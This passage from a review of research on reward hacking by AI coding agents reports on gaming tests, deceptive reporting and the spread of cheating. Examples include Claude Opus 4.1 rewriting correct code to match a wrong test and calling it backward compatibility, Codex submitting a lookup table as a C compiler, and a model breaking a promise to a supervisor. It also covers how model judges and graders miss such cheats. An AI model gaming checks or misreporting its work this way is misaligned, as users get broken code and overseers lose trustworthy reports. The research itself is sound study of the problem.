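**Model judges** did best. On the problems with fair tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one submission and missed no known case, and two older models made no errors. On the nine problems with unfair tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged two submissions and missed two cases, partly because the judges weren't shown the tests and mistook code written to match a wrong test for an honest error. Gabor and colleagues confirmed only 12 cases in total and reviewed mainly submissions that some method had flagged, so the judges may have missed others.

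Judges miss more cheating in larger programs. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude models acting as judges, without being told about the altered tests, caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case they missed, the task was to stop Django, a web framework, from using two outdated option names, but the altered test required the old name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote the code correctly, then reversed the priority when the test failed and described this as backward compatibility, which the judge accepted. EvilGenie's problems are short, and agents had ten minutes for each, so its results for judges probably don't apply to the longer projects in benchmarks such as SpecBench.

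### Graders, users and developers

An agent that writes working code may be trying to satisfy its user or the program that grades it, and the same code normally satisfies both. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these two motives by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents in which the two styles were swapped. If each copy then writes in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is trying to satisfy the grader rather than the user.

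They applied this to four checkpoints (saved copies) without safety training, taken from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether the documents opposed it to users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the conflict was between two of those rivals instead, the model's preference changed comparatively little during training.

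Following a grader's taste in quotation marks does no harm, so Højmark and colleagues also tried a choice that matters. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
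|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and mostly dishonest when it believed otherwise. A second evaluation, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. The method also passed a check on models that others had trained to cheat on unit tests. After such training, the grader's influence on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

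The evidence for a trend comes from one training run of an old model, and from short tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody measured. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an agent that behaves well under one grader will behave well under another.

An agent can also learn what a grader accepts from other agents' submissions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents, mostly GPT-5.6 Luna, LiveCodeBench problems from ImpossibleBench. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, labelled as accepted or rejected, and 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated.

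The teammate's example explains only part of that difference. Team agents also read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. When Vaid gave agents working alone the same information, 30 of 68 cheated. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%, which is a better estimate of the example's effect.

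A cheat in the record seems to influence agents both by acting as permission and by showing them how to pass a test that every correct program fails. Agents copied the same cheat less often when it had no "accepted" label, and adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. But even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated. Warnings from teammates worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. Following a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was labeled "accepted".

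Cheating carried over only partly to new problems. On a second problem in the same conversation, agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. A fresh agent that received only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

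Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate rose from 17% to 58% when the record contained one accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used one model and a planted cheat, so they show that accepting a cheat can spread cheating, but not how often this happens in working teams of agents.

### When following the tests is reasonable

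When a test contradicts the description, the description may be the one that's wrong. Suppose a shop's written specification gives a discount on orders over £100, and a test added yesterday expects an order of exactly £100 to get it. The shop may well have changed its policy without updating the document. Developers often use tests to record such decisions, so an agent that treats the test as the user's latest decision will often be right.

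High pass rates on wrong tests under the loosest prompt in ImpossibleBench are weak evidence of misconduct, because the prompt included instructions both to follow the specification and to "pass all tests", and an agent can't do both when a test is wrong. Gabor and colleagues add that without an instruction to leave tests alone, correcting a wrong one is arguably what a user would want. On the problem that accepts only (20250126, 1), writing in that answer gives the user a valid solution.

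But this defence doesn't cover most of the behaviour in these experiments. The main ImpossibleBench prompt included an instruction to stop if a test contradicted the description. An agent that believed the shop had changed its policy would change the rule for all orders, not add an exception for the one order in the test. And no user wants an error code that compares equal to every string. If agents were mainly taking tests for new instructions, they should cheat less on conflicting tests, which can't be read as a coherent request. GPT-5 did cheat less on them, but Claude Opus 4.1 cheated about as often and o3 cheated more.

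Vaid's experiments provide more direct evidence. When the record included a note that the visible test was faulty, GPT-4.1's rate of copying fell from 86% to 44%, which suggests that some agents had been treating the test as a guide to what was wanted. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate fell only from 95% to 81%, so most Luna agents still matched a test they had been told was wrong, even though their instructions forbade it.

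An agent that can't tell which source is right can usually do better by reporting the conflict than by choosing silently. *EPISTEME* (2026), which uses the same impossible tasks, treats reporting the faulty test as the right response. If accepting a wrong program is as bad as using ten verdicts, as assumed earlier, an agent should follow the test without asking only if it is more than 90% sure that the test is what the user wants. At 60%, the expected harm of following the test equals four verdicts, while that of asking equals one. If nobody is available to answer, the agent can follow the source more likely to be right and describe the conflict in its final message, so that the user can reverse the choice.

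## Experiments on what longer search does to the gap between proxy and target

A longer search gives an agent more chances to improve its program, but also to overfit it to the checks the agent can run. Which effect dominates depends on the errors in the proxy and can't be predicted from theory alone, so several teams have measured proxy and target side by side during long searches. The gap is often wide and sometimes grows when agents write large programs against narrow tests, but it can stay small through hundreds of attempts when they train predictive models.

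### Large programs and single-feature tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has agents write 30 programs almost from nothing, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, at about 110,000. For each program, the agent gets a specification, a skeleton to fill in, and visible tests that each exercise one feature. For a database, one visible test might select rows, another join two tables, and a third group rows by a column. The held-out tests combine these features, for example in one query that joins two tables, groups the result and filters the groups. Each program has on average 59 visible and 93 held-out tests.

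According to the specification, users will combine features in this way. A reference program passes every visible and held-out test. The gap is the share of visible tests an agent's program passes minus the share of held-out tests it passes.

The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. Nearly all of them ended up passing almost every visible test, but their held-out scores varied widely, so the visible score hardly separated good programs from bad ones.

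Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (the paper's abstract gives 28), or about 50 points between the smallest program and the largest. But length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

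### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign of gaming. In one of their cases, the gap did come from reward hacking. Codex was supposed to write a C compiler. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

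Such exploits were rare among the programs that Zhao and colleagues inspected. More often, the agent wrote each feature as a separate piece of code that couldn't work with the others. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a join. The agent had written an incomplete program, and the visible tests didn't reveal what was missing. The researchers say it wasn't deliberately gaming the tests in this case.

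An agent that doesn't game its tests can still have a large gap between its visible and held-out scores, because a test that combines features is harder to pass. Suppose every feature passes its own visible test but fails in 10% of other uses. If these faults are independent, a held-out test that uses four features passes with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves a gap of 34 points.

Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones despite similar visible scores, which also suggests that ability matters. Zhao and colleagues tested this more directly by adding visible tests that combined features. If the agents had only lacked feedback about combinations, the gap should have closed. It fell from 35 points to 9 on the database, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other programs. They conclude that richer tests help an agent that can do the work but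 has had no signal to do it. Even the database result is a little fragile, since that task has only 11 held-out tests and the improvement amounts to about three of them.

Some gaps come from a requirement that nobody thought to test. Zhao and colleagues also examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passed all of the more than 900 programs in a standard test collection that its developers had used. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of its failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that gives three arguments to a function that takes two. The standard collection checks that valid programs run correctly, so it had never exposed this fault. About half of SpecBench's held-out tests for this task came from the same collection, so the compiler's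 score on unfamiliar tests was lower than 83.3%.

### More steps on SpecBench

Each agent ran inside an outer program that decided which version of the code to work on next. Zhao and colleagues compared three:

- Linear revises the latest version and submits the last one.
- Autoresearch also revises one version after another, but submits the one with the highest visible score.
- AIDE keeps a tree of versions and usually builds on the one with the highest visible score.

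No strategy was best for every agent. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points with all three strategies. Codex got its highest held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

The C compiler task shows how selection can make the result worse. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE then selected the lookup table instead because it passed 97% of the visible tests, but it passed none of the held-out ones.

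Longer search didn't reliably close the gap between proxy and target. The average gap over the middle half of the runs stayed above zero throughout, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose late in the search. The 90th percentile of the gap often rose too. The average was flatter with Autoresearch.

A growing gap doesn't necessarily mean that the programs are getting worse. A program that does nothing fails every test and has a gap of zero. If a search takes a program from passing 40% of visible tests and 30% of held-out tests to passing 100% and 60%, the gap grows from 10 points to 40 even though the held-out score doubles. The held-out score itself would show whether more steps did harm, but the results by step include only the gap.

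The same team had earlier studied agents that speed up small programs for graphics processors. The agents could measure how fast each program ran by itself, but the target was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of tasks with a gain on the proxy exceeded the share with a gain on the target by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100 steps.

Zhao and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is too broad because it counts every proxy gain without a real gain. If a program takes 1% of training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 0.5%, which ordinary variation in timing could hide.

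They also tried asking the model to review its search for signs of exploitation whenever it reached a new best score. On the graphics programs, this cut the rate of what they called hacking from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second set of tasks, which included scheduling and packing problems, the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8%, so self-review is not a dependable remedy, at least in this form.

### A fixed, hidden evaluation on MLE-bench

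On MLE-bench, the proxy is usually much closer to the target because the validation data and the hidden test set contain examples of the same kind. Even so, earlier agents got worse when they searched for longer. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite experiments by Toledo and colleagues (2025), in which choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. The usual explanation was overfitting, meaning the agents had tuned their models to accidental features of the validation examples.

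Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected the measurements instead. In the earlier systems, each candidate could use its own random split of the data and report its own score, so the search tended to keep candidates that had drawn an easy split or contained faulty scoring code. Their system AIRA2 takes scoring away from the agent:

1. Before the search starts, the system divides the labelled data once, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice.
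2. The agent trains its models on the first part.
3. The system scores each model on the second part in a separate environment. The agent sees the score but never the correct answers.
4. When the search ends, the system uses the third part to choose the submission.

A fixed split makes candidates easier to compare because they are all scored on the same examples. Suppose two models are right 80% and 82% of the time. If each is scored on its own 1,000 random examples, the worse one comes out ahead about one time in eight. Suppose instead that both are scored on the same 1,000 examples, and that on average only the better model is right on 4% of them and only the worse one on 2%. The worse model then comes out ahead about one time in 200, because the examples that both get right or both get wrong no longer affect the comparison.

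To measure the effect, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 with and without this evaluation on 30 MLE-bench competitions. The table gives the average percentile rank against the human entrants:

| Hours of search | With hidden, fixed evaluation | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives the gain as 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, which doesn't match its table. Each rank has a standard error of about 4 points, so the effect is substantial whether the text or the table is correct. The evidence is weaker for Hambardzumyan and colleagues' claim that performance without the new evaluation peaked early and then fell. Between 24 and 72 hours, the average rank fell by only half a point and the medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%, which suggests that the search stalled.

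They argue against memorization on two grounds. If the search had been memorizing the second part of the data, test performance should eventually have fallen, but it kept rising. Memorization should also have made the untouched third part much better than the second for choosing the submission, but the difference was marginal. After 24 hours, the chosen submission ranked about 4 points below the one with the best test score, and the gap was slightly smaller after 72 hours.

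Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise caused the earlier decline. However, the comparison removes the fixed split, the hidden answers, the outside scoring and the separate final choice all at once. The final choice evidently contributed little, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the other three.

"Noise" is also an imprecise word for what they fixed, because some of the error was bias. The scoring function from the introduction, for example, always returned a perfect 0.0. Outside scoring protects against faults like that, while the fixed split reduces random error. The results are good evidence that unreliable measurement did more damage than memorization, but not that all of the error was random. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that true overfitting may still become a problem when agents have more computing power.

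### Selection gaps by search strategy

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured how much agents lose by choosing their own submissions. They gave the model GLM 5.2 one GPU and 24 hours for each of 29 MLE-bench competitions, and compared five ways of organizing the search. In four, an outer program starts a series of separate sessions. The fifth, which they call Malena, is a single long session in which the agent decides what to try.

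| Strategy | Rank of the submission with the best validation score | Rank of the submission with the best test score | Selection gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malena: one long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 (0.8–3.2) |
| Chain: revise the latest version | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 (1.4–2.9) |
| Greedy: revise the best-scoring version | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 (1.0–5.1) |
| UCB1: balance high scores against little-explored versions | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 (2.5–5.4) |
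| Best-of-N: start afresh each time | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 (4.3–9.6) |

Starting afresh produced submissions as good as those from the long session, but the agent was much worse at picking them out. Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that this is because each new session devises its own validation split, so its scores aren't comparable with those of other sessions. A single session can use the same split throughout. This hypothesis fits the AIRA2 results well.

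Part of every selection gap is unavoidable. The submission with the best test score got that score partly by luck, so even a perfect judge of quality would sometimes choose a different one. A strategy that produces more varied submissions will probably have a larger gap for this reason too.

A smaller gap also doesn't guarantee a better result. In further 12-hour runs, Brilliantov and colleagues tried three ways to help the agent choose among independent attempts:

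| Change | Chosen submission | Best by test score | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Stricter instructions on validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Fixed split with hidden answers | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| Shared starting program and validation method | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

The shared starting program cut the gap by more than half, mostly by making the best submissions worse. None of the three clearly improved the submission the agent chose, and each result is uncertain by several points.

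A fixed, hidden split made surprisingly little difference here, given that a similar change added 15 points or more in AIRA2. One likely reason is that independent attempts use the validation scores only once, to make the final choice. AIRA2 uses them throughout the search to decide which programs to build on, so one misleading score can affect everything that follows. The two experiments also used different models and time limits, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

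### How far a reused validation set can mislead

Textbooks advise using a held-out set once, because repeated use lets accidental features of its examples influence the choice of model. People reuse these sets constantly, but the harm has often been small. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared the public leaderboards of more than 100 Kaggle competitions, which entrants could see as they worked, with the final rankings on separate data. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. That same year, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks. Models scored lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. However, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reanalysed searches over model settings and found that overfitting to the validation score was common. It was usually mild, but occasionally led the search to select settings worse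 than the default.

Random error alone can't inflate a score very far when the validation set is large. If a model is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 5,000 examples is typically off by 0.57 percentage points. If an agent picks the best of 50 equally good models, the winner's score is too high by about 1.3 points on average. Picking the best of 5,000 raises that to about 2.1 points, so a hundred times more search adds less than one point. On a set of only 100 examples, picking the best of 50 would inflate the score by 9 points. These figures assume independent errors, but models scored on the same examples tend to make similar mistakes, which makes the inflation smaller.

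An agent does more than pick from a fixed list, though, because each score can influence what it tries next. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use an established result to limit the damage. For one model, fixed before anyone looks at the validation data, the chance that its score on n examples is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). If the final model has to be one of M models fixed in advance, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most M times as large. Setting this chance to δ and solving for ε gives

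$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

An agent that adapts can still satisfy this condition if all it learns about the validation set is a short message. Once the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed, each possible message leads to one model, so M is the number of possible messages. The resulting bound is called a description-length bound, because a result that takes few bits to describe can't depend on many details of the validation set.

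### One bit of feedback

Bertran and colleagues applied the bound to the ladder, a mechanism Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 for competition leaderboards. In their version, the agent submits a model and learns only whether that model beat the best one so far. They allowed at most 50 submissions and 7 improvements.

The first submission always counts as an improvement. By the time of the seventh, the other six can have fallen anywhere among the remaining 49 submissions, which gives 13,983,816 possible histories. Dividing a total error probability of 5% equally among the seven improvements, with 5,000 validation examples, gives

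$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 13{,}983{,}816 \times 7 / 0.05)}{2 \times 5{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{22.1}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.047$$

The seventh model's true accuracy is therefore within 4.7 percentage points of its validation score. For the first model, which has only one possible history, the margin is 2.4 points. Fourteen million possible histories only about double the margin because the margin depends on the logarithm of M.

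If the agent saw its exact accuracy after each submission, the same calculation would be much less useful. Accuracy on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 values, so 50 submissions can produce 5,001⁵⁰ histories, and the margin is about 21 points. The actual error is usually far smaller than this worst case.

The experiments used Claude Opus as the agent on eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predicting income from census data. One-bit feedback worked as well as full scores or slightly better on all eight. The agent seems to have needed the validation set mainly to distinguish between ideas with large effects, so exact scores mattered little. On the five classification tasks, a tighter form of the bound gave margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points. Validation accuracy differed from accuracy on untouched data by 0.0 to 1.9 points, within the margin each time.

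### Strategies that fit in a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues also limited the information that could come out of a search. They let an agent see full validation scores for up to several hundred attempts. A second agent then summarized each record-breaking strategy in at most 32 tokens, and a third tried to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data. The third agent couldn't see the validation set or the first agent's code or notes.

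Working from a summary, the third agent matched the original to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases. One summary described a language model by its number of layers, its width, its training algorithm and a few other choices. It still worked when cut to 16 tokens but failed at 8, when it no longer included details such as the number of examples per training step. Without a summary, the third agent did only as well as the first agent's opening attempt, so the summaries contained useful information.

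The description-length bound is very loose for these prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, a 32-token limit guarantees only that the validation score is within about 20 points of the true score. The reproductions are better evidence, because an agent that knows nothing about the validation set can't benefit from that set's accidental features. A result that such an agent can reproduce probably doesn't depend on them.

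To check that the method could detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues deliberately induced it. They gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize validation accuracy "at all costs". For several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, which made memorization more rewarding. Of 102 record-breaking models, 38 did more than 10% better on the validation set than on untouched data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. Attempts to reproduce the results from 128-token summaries fell short for all 38, and for 6 of the other 64. The test works well on blatant overfitting, but this experiment can't show how well it works on subtle cases.

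### Overfitting to six models

Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, found that an ordinary search produced severe overfitting. They wanted to estimate a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks by running only 32 of them. A coding agent had the results of six models and devised 34 methods for choosing the tasks and predicting the full score. The researchers tested each method by fitting it to five of the models and predicting the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. The agent saw the average error and could revise its method, but it never saw the results of a seventh model.

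Over the search, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 points to 4.00. The search did not help with a new model, and by the end the agent's measure of its own progress understated the error on that model by a factor of 400.

Here the proxy and target both measured errors in predicting a model's score. Aggarwal and colleagues had only six models, whereas Bertran and colleagues' ordinary runs used at least 5,000 validation examples. With n = 6, the formula above gives a margin of 55 percentage points even for a single method fixed in advance. The agent could also study all six models' results, so it had the same opportunity to fit them as the agents that Bertran and colleagues told to overfit. There was only one hidden model, so the small rise from 3.90 to 4.00 means little, but the failure to improve is clear.

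### Why the results differ

The experiments' results are compatible because the gaps have different causes. When the validation set and the final test are random samples from the same distribution, the gap is mostly noise, which a larger sample shrinks and the formula bounds. Longer search then does little harm, provided that the sample is large, the scoring is correct and the agent can't train on the answers. Although the proxy was reasonable in principle, the validation score stopped being a useful guide in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments because the sample was too small, and for the older MLE-bench agents because the scoring was unreliable.

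SpecBench's visible tests check features one at a time, while its held-out tests check them in combination. A thousand more single-feature tests would measure the single features more precisely, but a database could pass them all and still fail when a user groups the result of a join. The gap is then mainly bias, which the formula doesn't cover. More search may still improve the program, as long as the changes that raise the visible score also make the features work together. The visible score doesn't ensure this, and in the C compiler those changes made the features work together less well.

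Prediction tasks can have this problem too. If an agent validates a medical model on patients from one hospital and the final test uses patients from another, the ladder's guarantee applies only to new patients from the first hospital. The validation score can be accurate to within a point for those patients and still predict the final test result poorly.

Withholding a random tenth of the visible tests from the agent would reveal only some of these failures. Codex's lookup table would fail nearly all of the withheld tests, since it contained no answers for them. The database with separate code for each feature would probably pass most of them, because they would also test one feature at a time. Withholding some of the tests for the Angular table described earlier would have made no difference, because the withheld tests would have run the same demo page as the others.

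## Audits of the external verdict

Most of the experiments described so far count a program as wrong whenever it fails the hidden tests. If those tests are wrong, an agent that always defers to them repeats their mistakes, and researchers who use them to evaluate an agent's own tests get the wrong error rates. Several teams have therefore audited the hidden tests, mostly in SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks.

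### Hidden tests that reject correct work

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified before it stopped using the benchmark. It chose tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one specific solution. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

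One of these tasks is to make pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, show type hints in its diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the description never uses, so a working solution that gives its function another name fails before any test runs. In a SymPy task, the description reports one bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks it audited, or 59.4%. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered tasks that a good model kept failing, and tasks that reject correct solutions are likely to be among them. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

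*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) covered all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read a task's description and tests, and judged whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that the tests would reject. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models thought so. On 206 tasks whose status was already fairly clear from human audits and agents' results, this method flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. The models are probably less accurate on borderline tasks, and Aggarwal and Hu had no set of fair Pro tasks to check them on, so the Pro figure is less certain.

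One flagged task is to stop a date field in the web framework Django from crashing on very large numbers. The hidden test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". Returning the numbers the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would also stop the crash but would fail the test.

Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on flagged tasks. They reran 2,186 of leading agents' patches that had failed only the tests for the issue itself, and 61% passed. But loosening any test lets more patches through. When they had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, most of these from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on how many of the rejected patches were correct.

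For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI used an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents reviewed these tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers also reviewed them, five to a task, and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group examined the tasks that the filter had passed, so the benchmark may contain more broken tasks. A revised benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, starts from 119 tasks with publicly reported problems. According to Aggarwal and Hu, its makers changed 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow.

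Some hidden tests contradict the task description. In a task from the OpenLibrary project, the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Hidden tests that accept wrong work

SWE-bench judges a patch by running only the test files that the original human fix changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's full set of tests on 877 passing patches from three agents, and 7.8% of the patches failed. They also had a language model look for tests on which a patch and the human fix behave differently, and it found one for 29.6% of the patches.

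A patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 such patches and found that 22 were certainly wrong and 4 were correct, but they couldn't decide about the other 51. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. The true share could be much higher, because two thirds of the sample was undecided.

The software that reads the test results can also make errors. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that SWE-bench's log reader sometimes recorded a line of commentary as the name of a test, such as "Regression for #9362" in one Django task. A corrected reader exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes on SWE-bench Verified. New tests for 26 of the tasks exposed 92 such patches, and the two methods together exposed 169.

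The largest recount of passing patches is in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). It used GPT-5 to write tests for the code that each fix affects, then to write plausible but wrong fixes that passed those tests, and finally to write more tests that caught the wrong fixes. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, so a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have stronger tests.

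The new tests were not always fair either. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected them by hand, found those for 53 tasks too strict, and corrected them. Excluding these tasks reduces the rejected share to 15.2%. Even their main example, a Django task about passing a database password to another program, is debatable. The human fix converts the password to text first, and 25 patches that didn't do so failed a new test that uses a number as the password. The issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so this test may enforce the kind of unstated requirement that Aggarwal and Hu object to.

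In the two recounts, the stricter tests lowered the scores of 30 leading agents by an average of 14.6 points, while Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise such agents' scores by 7 to 12 points at most. Errors like these partly cancel in an average score, but not for an agent that has to decide what one rejection means.

Writing new graders by hand doesn't solve the problem of wrong verdicts. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit by Datacurve, a company that was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE. The audit found that SWE-Bench Pro's graders gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts reviewed. *Veritas* (2026) then tested DeepSWE's graders by removing one piece at a time from the reference solutions. On 36 of 106 tasks, a solution with a piece missing still got full marks. Some of those pieces may have been unnecessary, but probably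 not all.

A grader can also go wrong by relying on what a program reports about itself. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, asked agents to write a fluid simulator. One 134-line program evaluated formulas printed in the specification, without simulating anything, and reported its error as zero. After Liu, Dai and colleagues renamed one output field, their hidden grader gave the program full marks, because the grader read the reported error instead of calculating it.

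### Passes obtained by finding the fix

An agent can submit a correct patch and pass fair tests without having solved the problem. The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from public projects that fixed the bugs long ago, so an agent with internet access can sometimes look up the answer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 article from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain measured how often this happens. Cursor sells Composer, a model that competes with Claude Opus 4.8, the main model in the audit.

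Jain had an auditing agent read 731 runs by Opus 4.8 at its "Max" setting without knowing which had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out. Of all the runs, 57% found it on the public web and 9% found it in the project's version history, which included changes made after the bug report. Jain then removed the history and blocked internet access, apart from approved sites for installing packages:

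| Model | Normal score | Sealed score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor's own model lost the most, so the comparison doesn't simply flatter Cursor.

The two results for Opus 4.8 are consistent. If 63% of its successes were retrieved, they account for about 55 of its 87 points, leaving 32 for fixes it worked out. It scored 73 in the sealed setting, so it could evidently solve about three quarters of the retrieved tasks without looking them up. Retrieval therefore inflated the score by far less than 55 points. These figures depend on the auditing agent's judgement, for which Jain reports no error rate. Blocking the internet also removes legitimate help such as documentation.

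A verdict that credits an agent for retrieving an existing fix is flawed because people read the score as a measure of how well the agent repairs bugs that nobody has fixed yet. In ordinary work, a developer would usually be glad to learn that a fix already exists.

Sealing the environment can't remove what a model memorized in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a new Django option called edit_only, though the task description didn't. The model's reasoning included the detail that this option had appeared around Django 4.1. Overly strict tests therefore favour models that have seen the answer in training.

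### Maintainers' verdicts

Human reviewers can catch faults that no test covers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest rejected about half of the patches that had passed automated tests. The patches came from five models' attempts at 95 issues. The maintainers knew that each patch had passed but couldn't run the project's usual checks, and METR told them not to object if a patch came without tests.

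METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate at which maintainers accepted human-written patches. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from that small sample. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the adjusted gap between 15 and 29 points.

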